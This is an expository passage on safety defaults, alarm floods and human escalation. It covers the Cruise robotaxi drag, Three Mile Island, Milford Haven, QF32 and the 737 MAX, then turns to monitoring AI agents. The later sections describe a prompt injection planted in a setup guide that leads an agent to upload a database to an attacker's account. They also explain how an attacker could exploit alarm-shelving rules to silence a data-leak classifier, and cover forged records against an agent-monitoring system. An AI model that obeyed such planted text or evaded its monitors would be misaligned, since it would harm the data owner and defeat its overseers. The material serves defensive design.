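Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that, after a collision, the software could either pull the car over out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software had identified a side impact, so it pulled the car over.

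Exponent found a second error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on the car's map, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on.

The aim of the manoeuvre was a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman explains that, despite its name, this means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available. The standard that defines the term excludes safety from its scope. Cruise's car had arguably met the definition at 1.78 seconds, before it moved again to stop elsewhere.

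Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff. They connected within five seconds, so a delay of little more than three seconds would have let somebody look before the car moved. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged the design. NHTSA's findings suggest that a short wait on a city street would have added little risk, although there are good reasons to clear a lane quickly, especially on a fast road at night.

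The car also had evidence that something was wrong. One camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Seconds earlier, the software had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away. An arbiter that treated a lost track as "unable to judge" would have kept the car still. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it.

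The alert that ended the dragging came from a comparison of wheel speeds, which was not designed to detect pedestrians. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A monitor can catch a hazard its designers did not have in mind, but it does not replace a monitor designed to detect that hazard directly.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It publicly estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles by the time of the collision. Ordinary driving could easily have missed the fault, so engineers have to test rarely used defaults deliberately.

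### Keeping a second driver ready

A vehicle can avoid some emergency stops if another system is ready to drive. Mobileye (2024), which makes automated driving systems, uses three parts:

- The primary plans a path for the car.
- The guardian checks whether that path is safe and feasible but does not plan one itself.
- The fallback is another driving system with its own path, which the car follows if the guardian rejects the primary's.

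Mobileye presents this as a generalisation of two-out-of-three voting. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, the two methods give the same result. If the guardian agrees with the primary, they form the majority. If they disagree, the fallback must match one of them, so following the fallback means following the majority. If one system recommends turning left, another turning right and the third going straight on, there is no majority, but the guardian can still check whether the primary's path is acceptable.

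The error rate is also the same as for a vote. Suppose the primary and the fallback each plan a bad path 1% of the time, and the guardian wrongly accepts 1% of bad paths and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. If all errors are independent, the chance that the car follows a bad path is

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03%

The first term covers a bad path that the guardian accepts. The second covers a bad path that it rejects when the fallback path is also bad, and the third covers a good path that it rejects in favour of a bad fallback. Each case requires two errors. As with voting, the figure is much too optimistic if the components tend to fail in the same situations.

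The arrangement still needs a default for when its own parts fail. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models four designs for automated motorway driving. One has a main driving system, a monitor, a fallback and two identical decision units, and it responds to failures as follows.

| Failure | Response | Result in the model |
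|---|---|---|
| The main system is silent or the monitor rejects its path | The fallback brings the car to a controlled stop | Safe |
| The fallback is silent or the monitor rejects its path | The main system brings the car to a controlled stop | Safe |
| The monitor is silent | The car carries out a stop stored in advance | Safe 85% of the time |
| Both decision units fail | The car carries out a stop stored in advance | Safe 85% of the time |
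| The main system plans an unsafe path and the monitor accepts it | None | Unsafe |

The stored stop is the last resort. It follows a preset action, such as braking at a fixed rate, so it cannot adapt to traffic the way a working driving system can. The 85% figure is an assumption, and Drago and colleagues also tried 75% and 95%.

A second design compares the outputs of three complete driving systems and needs two of them to be similar. The systems run different software, so they can disagree even when none has a fault. In the worst case tested, such disagreement forced the car to use the stored stop about once in 10,000 hours of driving. At that rate, about 39% of cars would need an emergency stop within 5,000 hours, and since 15% of those stops fail, about 6% of cars would end up in an unsafe state without any part having failed. A system that stops the car whenever too few outputs agree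 therefore needs a very reliable way of stopping, and this version was the least safe of those compared.

Continuing after a failure has its own risk, because there may be no backup left to handle the next one. In one model of car designs, the two most likely to end in a safe stop over the very long run generally stop at the first failure. Over periods of up to 35,000 hours, however, the safest design was one that can keep driving after some failures. The model doesn't include repairs, so the results for shorter periods are probably a better guide to cars that are serviced regularly.

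A long running time is not evidence of safety. In some of the designs, cars ran longer when a larger share of failures produced wrong output instead of silence, because a silent monitor makes the car stop at once, while one that gives wrong answers can leave it driving.

All these results depend on assumed failure rates, and the model gives similar parts the same rate in every design. The results are useful for comparing policies but not for predicting how often a real car would fail.

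### What fail-closed and fail-open cost

Pathak and Jain measured both settings in their system for monitoring teams of AI agents. The agents sign records of their operations, and the system checks these records against its policies. The researchers then attacked the records.

| Attack | Default | Attacks that got through | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged records | Fail-closed | 1.3% | 8.2% |
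| Forged records | Fail-open | 18.4% | 0% |
| Old records sent again | Fail-closed | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Missing records | Fail-closed | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Missing records | Fail-open | 7.7% | 0% |

The system detected 98.7% of forgeries under both settings, so the difference between 1.3% and 18.4% presumably comes from how it handled records it could not verify. If 50 of every 1,000 operations had forged records, and the lost availability consisted of refused operations, fail-closed would stop about nine more attacks and refuse 82 operations. It would be the better setting if a successful attack did more harm than about ten refusals.

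Against missing records, fail-closed had a drawback and no measured benefit. The 7.7% that got through were the omissions that the system failed to detect. A default takes effect only when the system detects uncertainty, so neither setting helps with an undetected omission.

Pathak and Jain do not use one setting for everything. They divide operations into three tiers by risk:

- High-risk operations, which involve European citizens' personal data, are fail-closed. They make up 18% of the total.
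- For medium-risk operations (35%), the system redirects the operation.
- For low-risk operations (47%), it only raises an alert.

Under forgery, the system lost availability because it refused high-risk operations that it could not verify. If the 8.2% is a share of all operations, it is nearly half of the high-risk ones. A team that handles European customers' data could therefore have its work badly disrupted while the overall figure still looked tolerable. Failing closed also lets attackers cause that disruption on purpose by forging records to trigger refusals.

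How long a stop lasts also matters. If an agent commits violations too quickly for the normal escalation, the system quarantines it at once, and only an operator can release it. This prevents the agent from restarting and repeating the violations. But the operator may take hours to arrive, and the stop has to stay harmless until then, even if the agent was halfway through a change.

Like the prototype's other results, the percentages may not carry over to a large company. The result for missing records is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how defaults work.

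### Falling back to a weaker model

Language model developers have started to replace some refusals with degraded operation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that check users' requests and said that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer requests on some topics. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

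*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, adds that the system can instead be set to refuse flagged requests, and that users see a message when the weaker model is answering. Without this message, a user might trust the answer too much or blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes.

This arrangement makes false alarms less harmful. A biology student whose harmless question sets off a classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to flag doubtful cases, and according to TechSpot it acknowledged that some harmless requests would go to the older model. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes both correct alerts and false alarms, so it does not show how often harmless requests went to the older model.

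Switching to a weaker model reduces the risk only if the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. Opus 4.8 would presumably be less help to somebody building a cyberweapon. Anthropic blocks some other requests to its Fable models, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback.

The same idea could provide a default for a crashed classifier. Sending every unchecked request to the weaker model would avoid both a complete outage and unchecked access to the stronger one. This would work less well for an agent in the middle of a task, because a weaker model that took over a half-finished database migration might make mistakes the stronger one would have avoided. For agents, it may be safer to reduce permissions, for instance by letting the agent read files and report problems but not change anything.

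### Choosing a default

A designer can choose a default by considering whether the company can undo it, how long it stays harmless and how much function it gives up. One reasonable procedure is:

1. List the responses that are still available after the fault.
2. Set aside any whose harm nobody could undo, unless nothing else is left.
3. Estimate when somebody will be able to decide, and keep the responses that stay harmless until then.
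4. Of those, choose the one that gives up the least function.
5. If no response lasts long enough, use the time available to move to a state that does. If there is no such state, compare the expected harms.

In the database example, suppose nobody can decide before 8 a.m. The default then has to stay harmless for 8 hours and 20 minutes.

| Response | Can the company undo it? | How long is it harmless? | What function is lost? |
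|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the upload | No, if the data leaks | Unknown | None |
| Block the upload and wait | Until midnight | 20 minutes | The move to the cloud is late |
| Stop the agent until tomorrow | Until midnight, if somebody restarts it | 20 minutes | All the agent's work |
| Run the backup script | Yes, by deleting the copy | Indefinitely | The move to the cloud is late |

Only the backup script lasts long enough, but the arbiter does not have to run it immediately. If the copy takes eight minutes, it must start by 11:52 p.m. The arbiter can block the upload at 11:40, ask a person, and start the script at 11:50 if there is no answer. This gives the person ten minutes to choose a better option and leaves two minutes to spare.

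If the spare disk is full, no harmless state is within reach and only the last step of the procedure remains. With the earlier figures of $2 million for a leak and an expected $90,000 for blocking the upload, blocking is the better choice only if the chance of a leak is above

$90,000 / $2,000,000 = 4.5%

Now suppose the data-leak classifier has crashed and no other monitor has raised an alert. If only 100 in a million actions are leaks, the expected cost of the upload is $200, and failing open is clearly better. But an attacker might crash the classifier with a malformed file. If one crash in ten happened that way, the arbiter should block the upload, even though the database would probably be lost.

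Permanently setting the classifier to fail-open or fail-closed leaves the deadline out of the decision. If the old server were due to run for another week, the arbiter should block the upload after any crash, because waiting until morning would do the company almost no harm.

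## Alarm floods in industrial plants, cockpits and software

An arbiter with sensible rules and a safe default can still fail if a person has to read the alerts and too many arrive at once. Engineers call this an alarm flood, where an alarm is an alert that an operator must act on. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, defines a flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The guidance draws on the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191. The international standard is IEC 62682.

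The gap between the two limits prevents a flood from ending and restarting whenever the rate dips. If an operator gets 3, 14, 8, 6 and 4 alarms in successive ten-minute periods, the flood starts in the second period and ends in the fifth.

In normal operation, the target is about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement return to normal. A flood is therefore more than ten times the normal workload. The guidance suggests that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in flood, or about 100 minutes a week.

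Many plants are far from these targets. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares typical figures for three industries with the EEMUA benchmark:

| | EEMUA benchmark | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms standing (still active) | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
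| Share ranked high | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The identical 35% in all three industries looks like a rough estimate, but the peaks are so far above ten that precision hardly matters.

Ships also have alarm floods. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes an analysis of 40 million events from 11 ships. One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, although its engineering officers had estimated 22, and some floods lasted for days. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* gives the highest peak as 4,691 alarms in ten minutes.

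### How one fault sets off many alarms

If a cooling pump in a chemical plant stops, for example, the operator can get alarms for low flow and low pressure within seconds. Temperatures then rise past their "high" thresholds and, a few minutes later, past their "high-high" ones. If the unit shuts down, the units it feeds run short of material and raise alarms of their own.

Every one of these alarms could be correct. Their number depends on how many thresholds the disturbance crosses, not on how many things have broken. If the pump failure pushes 20 measurements past two thresholds each, the operator gets 40 alarms. If four of those alarms flicker on and off ten times each, the total rises to 76. The operator therefore gets the most alarms during a large disturbance, when they have the least attention to spare.

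A designer who considers alarms one at a time may never notice that together they overload the operator. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) studied 15 ships, and its foreword describes overload as an unintended consequence of combining many individual alarm requirements. Each requirement may have a good reason, such as a past accident, but nobody is responsible for the total number of alarms.

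### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped and part of the reactor core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be a danger, but the commission found that nobody had resolved the problem.

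The control room was also hard to read before the accident. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit. A new light among 52 old ones is easy to miss, and operators who see the same lights every day learn to disregard them. The US nuclear regulator later required plants to review their control room designs.

Priority ranking failed at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales, though it might have helped at Three Mile Island. On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike upset the refinery, and for several hours alarms arrived every two or three seconds. Operators did not notice liquid building up in a vessel meant to separate it from gas. The vessel overfilled, and the escaping material exploded. Repairs cost about £48 million.

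Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former inspector for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the last 11 minutes, in which two operators faced 275 alarms. If they shared the alarms equally, each operator received 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the flood limit, and had less than five seconds for each one. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many only gave information, so the ranking did not help the operators find the important ones.

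HSE recommended that safety-critical alarms look different from other alarms, that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can monitor, and that ultimate safety not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. The last recommendation is the most demanding, because a plant should still be safe if the operator misses every alarm, for instance because an automatic trip shuts it down.

HSE then supported the first edition of EEMUA 191, published in 1999. According to HSE, the current principles of EEMUA 191 include a defined response for every alarm and enough time to carry it out. Sites with major hazards must now give the regulator evidence that they design and review their alarm systems properly.

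Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, warn that alarm counts alone are poor evidence, because a plant could have a low average alarm rate and still display its most important alarm where nobody can find it. They developed a tool for checking critical alarms against 35 statements, which takes about 15 minutes per alarm. If 5% of the alarms at a plant like Milford Haven were critical, checking them all would take about 25 hours.

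### Qantas 32

Alarm floods can also occur in cockpits. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst minutes after take-off from Singapore. Debris pierced the left wing and damaged many systems. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's “professional” response* mentions reports of more than 50 warnings on the aircraft's central monitoring display, including some that two other engines were degraded.

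The crew worked through the required actions and landed safely with all 469 people on board, according to *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB. It helped that there were five crew members, that the display set out procedures for the failures, and that the aircraft could still fly while they dealt with the list, which took most of an hour.

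This is therefore weak evidence that ordinary crews can handle 50 warnings. Two pilots with five minutes to act might have done much worse. The ATSB made recommendations about engine parts and the damage a burst engine can do, but none about the number of warnings.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents faced fewer alerts but had much less time. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor read far too high, about 20 degrees above the right sensor on the first flight and 59 degrees above it on the second.

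That reading activated the stick shaker on the captain's side, although the aircraft was not stalling. It made the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree, which produced separate alerts. It also caused MCAS, an automatic system that adjusts the horizontal tail, to push the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The most urgent action was to stop MCAS, but none of the alerts identified it.

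*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, examines how Boeing had assessed this hazard. In a simulator, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would have and observed how pilots responded. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots got no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it immediately.

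On real flights, the three crews responded to the same kind of fault in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with another crew. That crew eventually switched off the automatic adjustment, went through three checklists and landed. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a third warning light, all caused by the bad reading.

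The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers assess every alert a fault could produce and that aircraft have diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most important action. US rules already required alerts to be understandable when several appear together, but the FAA had no standard method for checking this.

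Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA expanded the procedure for a runaway tail adjustment, but this did not prevent the second crash. Before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, the FAA required software that compares both sensors before MCAS acts. Congress passed a law that year requiring newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help crews set priorities. In 2022 it exempted the remaining 737 MAX models on condition that Boeing make other improvements, including a way to silence false stall warnings.

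Comparing the sensors addresses the cause of the alerts, whereas a better display would only have helped the pilots interpret them. A display can also mislead if it lists the consequences of a fault but not the fault itself. French investigators found that the failure messages on Air France 447 did not help the crew quickly diagnose the blocked pitot tubes.

### Reducing the number of alarms

Most remedies for alarm floods are decades old. In *Synopsis*, Campbell Brown (1997) summarises a meeting of British engineers that included measured results from several plants. The same methods still appear in current guides, such as *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of EEMUA 191.

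The simplest remedy is to make engineers justify each alarm. If the operator has nothing to do in response, the system should log the event without raising an alarm. At one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity, and one of them activated 921 times in a week. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%. This reduced the average rate by 26%, but operators still got more than seven alarms every ten minutes, down from ten.

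On the ships that Lloyd's Register studied, the ten most frequent alarms made up 39% of the total on average. The crew of one cruise ship cut its alarm load by 21% in a week by working on these, and information from the crew led to a further 27% reduction. The causes were mostly ordinary, such as badly adjusted instruments. Fixing such faults makes normal running much quieter, but it may do little against a flood from dozens of sensors that are working correctly.

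Limiting the number of high-priority alarms helps more during a flood. The usual target is 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a burst of 100 alarms with that distribution, the operator would have five to read first, compared with 35 if the high-priority share were the 35% that the Energy Institute gives as typical. The share in a burst may differ from the plant-wide share, so engineers should check it against records of past upsets.

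Delays and deadbands remove alarms that flicker. With a deadband of width d, an alarm with threshold H behaves as follows for a measurement x:

alarm on when x ≥ H  alarm off when x ≤ H − d

If a tank's alarm is set at 80% and waves move the level between 79% and 81%, the alarm could sound with every wave. A deadband of 3 percentage points reduces this to one alarm. A delay also reduces repeated alarms, by raising an alarm only if the condition lasts, say, 30 seconds. A delay that long is harmless for a tank that would take an hour to overflow but unacceptable for a terrain warning. In the pump example, either method could reduce the 76 alarms to 40.

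Engineers can then suppress a lower alarm when a higher one for the same measurement activates, because the operator gains nothing from the "high" alarm once the temperature passes "high-high". In the pump example, this leaves 20 alarms on the list, although the operator will still have heard the other 20.

Related alarms can also share one entry. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has four redundant sets of reactor protection equipment. Its engineers found that combining alarms with the same cause could reduce 696 alarms to 233. A combined entry should still indicate when only one of the four sets has raised an alarm, because the disagreement may mean a sensor has failed.

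### Suppression by plant state

State-based suppression turns off alarms that are expected in the plant's current state, such as start-up or shutdown. For example, a low-flow alarm gives the operator no new information when the pump is stopped. The supplier of one such program told the 1997 meeting that it had reduced the alarms caused by a heater trip from 176 to 14 over 45 minutes. BP tested the same software at its Grangemouth refinery and got reductions of 18% and 23.5% in two trips. Buyers will probably get results closer to BP's unless they configure the rules for nearly every alarm in a unit.

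Sizewell B combined state-based suppression with grouping and shelving. Its operators got about 730 alarms a day, compared with an estimated 6,500 without these measures. The system still recorded most of the rest, nearly 6,000 a day, as "information" that did not demand the operator's attention. The 730 alarms still averaged about five every ten minutes, and half of them came from 70 of the station's roughly 11,000 alarms.

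Another approach is to show which alarm came first. In the pump example, "pump stopped" would appear at the top, with the low flows and high temperatures below it. This works well when sensors respond quickly. But if a slow leak sets off a pressure alarm before anyone detects the leak, the first alarm shows only a consequence of the leak.

EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, suggests a simpler aid that removes no information. Many of the alarms that follow a reactor trip are the same every time, so the system can highlight the others to show the operator what is unusual about this trip.

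Finally, an operator or the system can shelve an alarm, which means hiding it for a limited time. At Drax, a British power station, the system shelves any alarm that activates ten times in five minutes:

1. The alarm disappears for 20 minutes, and its entry on the list changes colour.
2. The alarm returns for a 20-minute trial.
3. If it repeats too often again, the system shelves it for twice as long, up to a maximum of 640 minutes.

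The system could hide an alarm that kept repeating for periods of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 minutes, a total of 21 hours, with only short trials in between. The faulty sensor would stop bothering the operator, but a real hazard that arose during the last period could go unnoticed for more than ten hours.

### Do fewer alarms improve the response?

Reducing the number of alarms is easier than showing that operators then perform better. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) describes a test of six two-person crews in a full reactor simulator. Each crew completed 16 trials with different alarm systems. Removing nuisance alarms cut the number of alarms by about 50%, and removing redundant alarms as well cut it by about 75% in total.

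Performance barely changed, and every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively even with no alarm reduction. The researchers concluded that all the alarm systems were well designed and that the crews could get the same information elsewhere. Six crews are also too few to reveal a modest benefit. Alarm reduction might still have helped at Milford Haven, where the alarms were badly ranked and the operators missed the hazard.

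The operators clearly preferred the largest reduction. They also wanted suppressed alarms to go to a separate list that they could open, because a permanent display of low-priority alarms might distract them. In 16 scenarios, they identified no important information that the rules had removed. But designers cannot foresee every disturbance, so this result offers limited reassurance about accidents that nobody has simulated.

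In *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 51658* (2024), inspectors from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, named two features of the new power station as good practice. One reduces alarms during disturbances to a manageable level, and the other is an automatic diagnosis system that reduces distraction.

### Deepwater Horizon and the hidden alarm

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm was on an "inhibited" setting. Gas detections could still appear on a control panel, but they could not set off the alarm across the rig. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. The crew had to sound the alarm by hand, and did so only after the explosions had started.

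Nobody can be sure that an automatic alarm would have saved lives, since some of the victims were close to the well. But inhibiting it was a dangerous response to a reasonable complaint. Voting could have reduced false alarms while keeping the alarm automatic, for instance by sounding it only when two gas detectors agreed.

Even a carefully designed suppression rule can hide a true alarm. On Air France 447, a 60-knot limit that is sensible for an aircraft on the ground silenced the stall warning in flight.

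Informal suppression is harder to control. During one cruise ship's departure, Lloyd's Register saw a watchkeeper silence 34 of 42 alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The ship recorded 106 alarms in the same period. The watchkeeper had overlooked some of the others, and some had not sounded again because the watchkeeper had silenced them earlier without acknowledging them. On some ships, crews physically bypass alarm circuits.

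A designer can reduce these risks by giving every suppression a time limit, an owner and a place on a visible list. EEMUA covers the authorisation of suppression and the display of suppressed alarms. The most critical alarms should be exempt from suppression, which is practical only if there are few of them.

### Floods in software for AI agents

One unusual input can set off many of an AI agent's monitors at once, just as one stopped pump pushes many of a plant's readings past their alarm thresholds. Even a harmless fault, such as an expired password for a storage account, can have this effect. The agent may retry the same upload a dozen times, and each attempt may set off the permission rule, the data-leak classifier and the anomaly detector.

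An automatic arbiter can process 275 alerts in a fraction of a second, so the limit of ten in ten minutes applies only where a person has to read them. Repeated alerts can still mislead software. For example, Pathak and Jain's escalation rule, which counts violations, could quarantine an agent for a dozen alerts that all came from one expired password. Repeats from one cause also add little evidence that a hazard is real, so an arbiter should group alerts by cause before it counts them.

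Suppose the agent in the database example reads a setup guide in which an attacker has planted an instruction to upload the database to the attacker's account.

| Time (p.m.) | What the agent does | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 11:20 | Reads the setup guide | 1: input probe |
| 11:21 | Tries to upload the database | 2–4: permission rule, data-leak classifier, anomaly detector |
| 11:22 | Tries again with a new file name | 5–7: the same three monitors |
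| 11:23 | Tries again with a compressed file | 8–10: permission rule, anomaly detector, and the data-leak classifier, which reports that it cannot read the file |
| 11:24 | Waits | 11: a counter of refused commands. 12: a deadline monitor, because the database still has no second copy |

These 12 alerts in about five minutes are already a flood by the industrial measure. An arbiter could turn them into one incident in four steps:

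1. **Merge repeats.** The permission rule and the anomaly detector each get one entry with a count of three, and the data-leak classifier gets one with a count of two. The unreadable file remains separate because "unable to judge" is a different report. This leaves seven entries.
2. **Link entries that share an object.** The attacker's account appears in the guide and in every attempted upload, the counter refers to those same attempts, and the deadline alert concerns the same database.
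3. **Put the probable cause first.** The person on duty sees that the setup guide told the agent to send the database to an unknown account.
4. **List every response still needed.** Somebody has to isolate the guide, block the account and copy the data before midnight.

The last step is needed because isolating the guide and blocking the account deals with the first 11 alerts but not the twelfth, the deadline alert. If an arbiter hid that alert as a consequence of the attack, the database would be lost at midnight.

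Grouping by time alone would be riskier. If the spare disk developed a fault at 11:22, its alert would arrive among the others and be hidden in the same incident, even though the backup script needs that disk. Linking alerts only when they share an account, a file or a command would keep the disk alert separate. This method depends on monitors recording those details in the same format, which is unlikely if they come from different vendors.

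An attacker can also exploit rules meant to prevent alarm floods. If a company copied the Drax rule for its data-leak classifier, an attacker could silence the classifier by making the agent attempt, within five minutes, ten harmless uploads that look like leaks. The attacker could then steal the database during the next 20 minutes. This risk is smaller in a plant, where sensors usually fail by accident. For monitors that guard against attacks, it is safer to suppress repeated notifications but still block each action.

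### Evidence from security centres

The closest large body of evidence comes from centres where analysts watch for attacks on computer networks. In a May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI methods for screening alerts. They describe four stages: filtering out alerts that are probably harmless, ranking the rest, grouping related ones into incidents, and using language models to help analysts understand them.

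Filtering security alerts can greatly reduce analysts' work. The DeepCASE system groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a whole group at once, and it reduced their workload by about 90%. Another approach reduced false positives in a company's records by 53%. Both effects are much larger than what BP measured at Grangemouth, perhaps because security alerts contain more repetition.

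The main risk is again that the filter removes an alert about a real attack. According to the survey, systems in use typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of true alerts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what analysts would do without the filter. Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is from a real attack, and its analysts can examine 1,000 of them.

| Method | Alerts examined | Chance that the real one is among them |
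|---|---|---|
| Examine 1,000 at random | 1,000 | 10% |
| Filter out 90%, losing 2% of true alerts | 1,000 | 98% |

The filter hides about one attack every 50 days, but without it, analysts who chose alerts at random would miss nine in ten attacks. Ranking the alerts by severity would work better than choosing at random, so the filter's real benefit is smaller. If the analysts had time to examine all 10,000 alerts, the filter would only make them miss more attacks.

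Grouping can also reveal attacks that no single alert would show. A suspicious e-mail, an unusual login and a large transfer may each come from a different tool and look minor, but together they may show an intruder stealing data. A filter that discards minor alerts before grouping would destroy this evidence. For AI agents, too, a designer should group alerts before suppressing any, or at least keep the suppressed ones for later grouping.

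Only a small share of the studies tested a system in a working security centre, and several of those share authors with the survey. Nearly all the leading studies of alert grouping used public test data or simulated attacks, and few measured how much time analysts saved. Researchers also seldom test whether an attacker could make the filter classify malicious alerts as harmless.

A filter's performance can also fall after deployment, because both attacks and normal activity change. A study that mixes old and new alerts in its training and test data makes the filter look better than it is, because the filter has trained on alerts newer than some of those it is tested on. A company using such a filter on its agents' alerts should therefore train it on earlier months, test it on later ones, and regularly have somebody examine a random sample of the alerts it suppressed.

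## Handing the decision to a person

Many of the designs described so far end by handing the decision to a person. A permission rule does this when a destination is unlisted, and SARC does it when no action meets every constraint. Engineers call this escalation. The arbiter suspends the action, sends a request to a reviewer and waits for an answer.

Escalation works only if the reviewer knows something relevant that the monitors cannot detect, answers in time to change the outcome, and stays careful as requests accumulate. In the database example, it works well if the person on duty knows that the company approved the storage account last week, answers before 11:50 p.m., and has not spent the day approving 200 similar requests.

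### What a reviewer can add

People often have information that no monitor receives, such as a conversation with a colleague about the storage account. But a reviewer who sees only the command and the alert has no more evidence than the classifier had.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who oversee AI agents are usually badly placed to judge them. An agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it may be impossible in practice to find out why it changed its plan. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also expect reviewers to lose skill over time, because operators get less practice as systems do more alone. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so this loss of skill is plausible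 but not yet well measured in people who review agents' alerts.

Anthropic has measured how much a reviewer adds to a classifier. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The auto mode classifier then judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
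|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

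The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they were not protecting their own code. An engineer responsible for a production database might check more carefully. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person will do the classifier's job more reliably.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labelled 125 actions of a coding agent: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately difficult, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Three simulated reviewers then labelled the same actions. They were language models with instructions to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

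κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The three reviewers' agreement scored 0.52, which Turan calls moderate, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so the outcome for at least 42 actions would have depended on which reviewer was on duty. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers.

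A reviewer, like a second monitor, helps most by using evidence that the other monitors did not, for example by calling the colleague who set up the storage account.

### Waiting for an answer

Besanson treats escalation as a queue. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each of c reviewers can handle μ per hour. The mean wait before a reviewer starts on a request is

W = P(all reviewers are busy) / (cμ − λ)

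With one reviewer, the chance that the reviewer is busy is λ/μ, so

W = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

Suppose one reviewer clears 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes on average.

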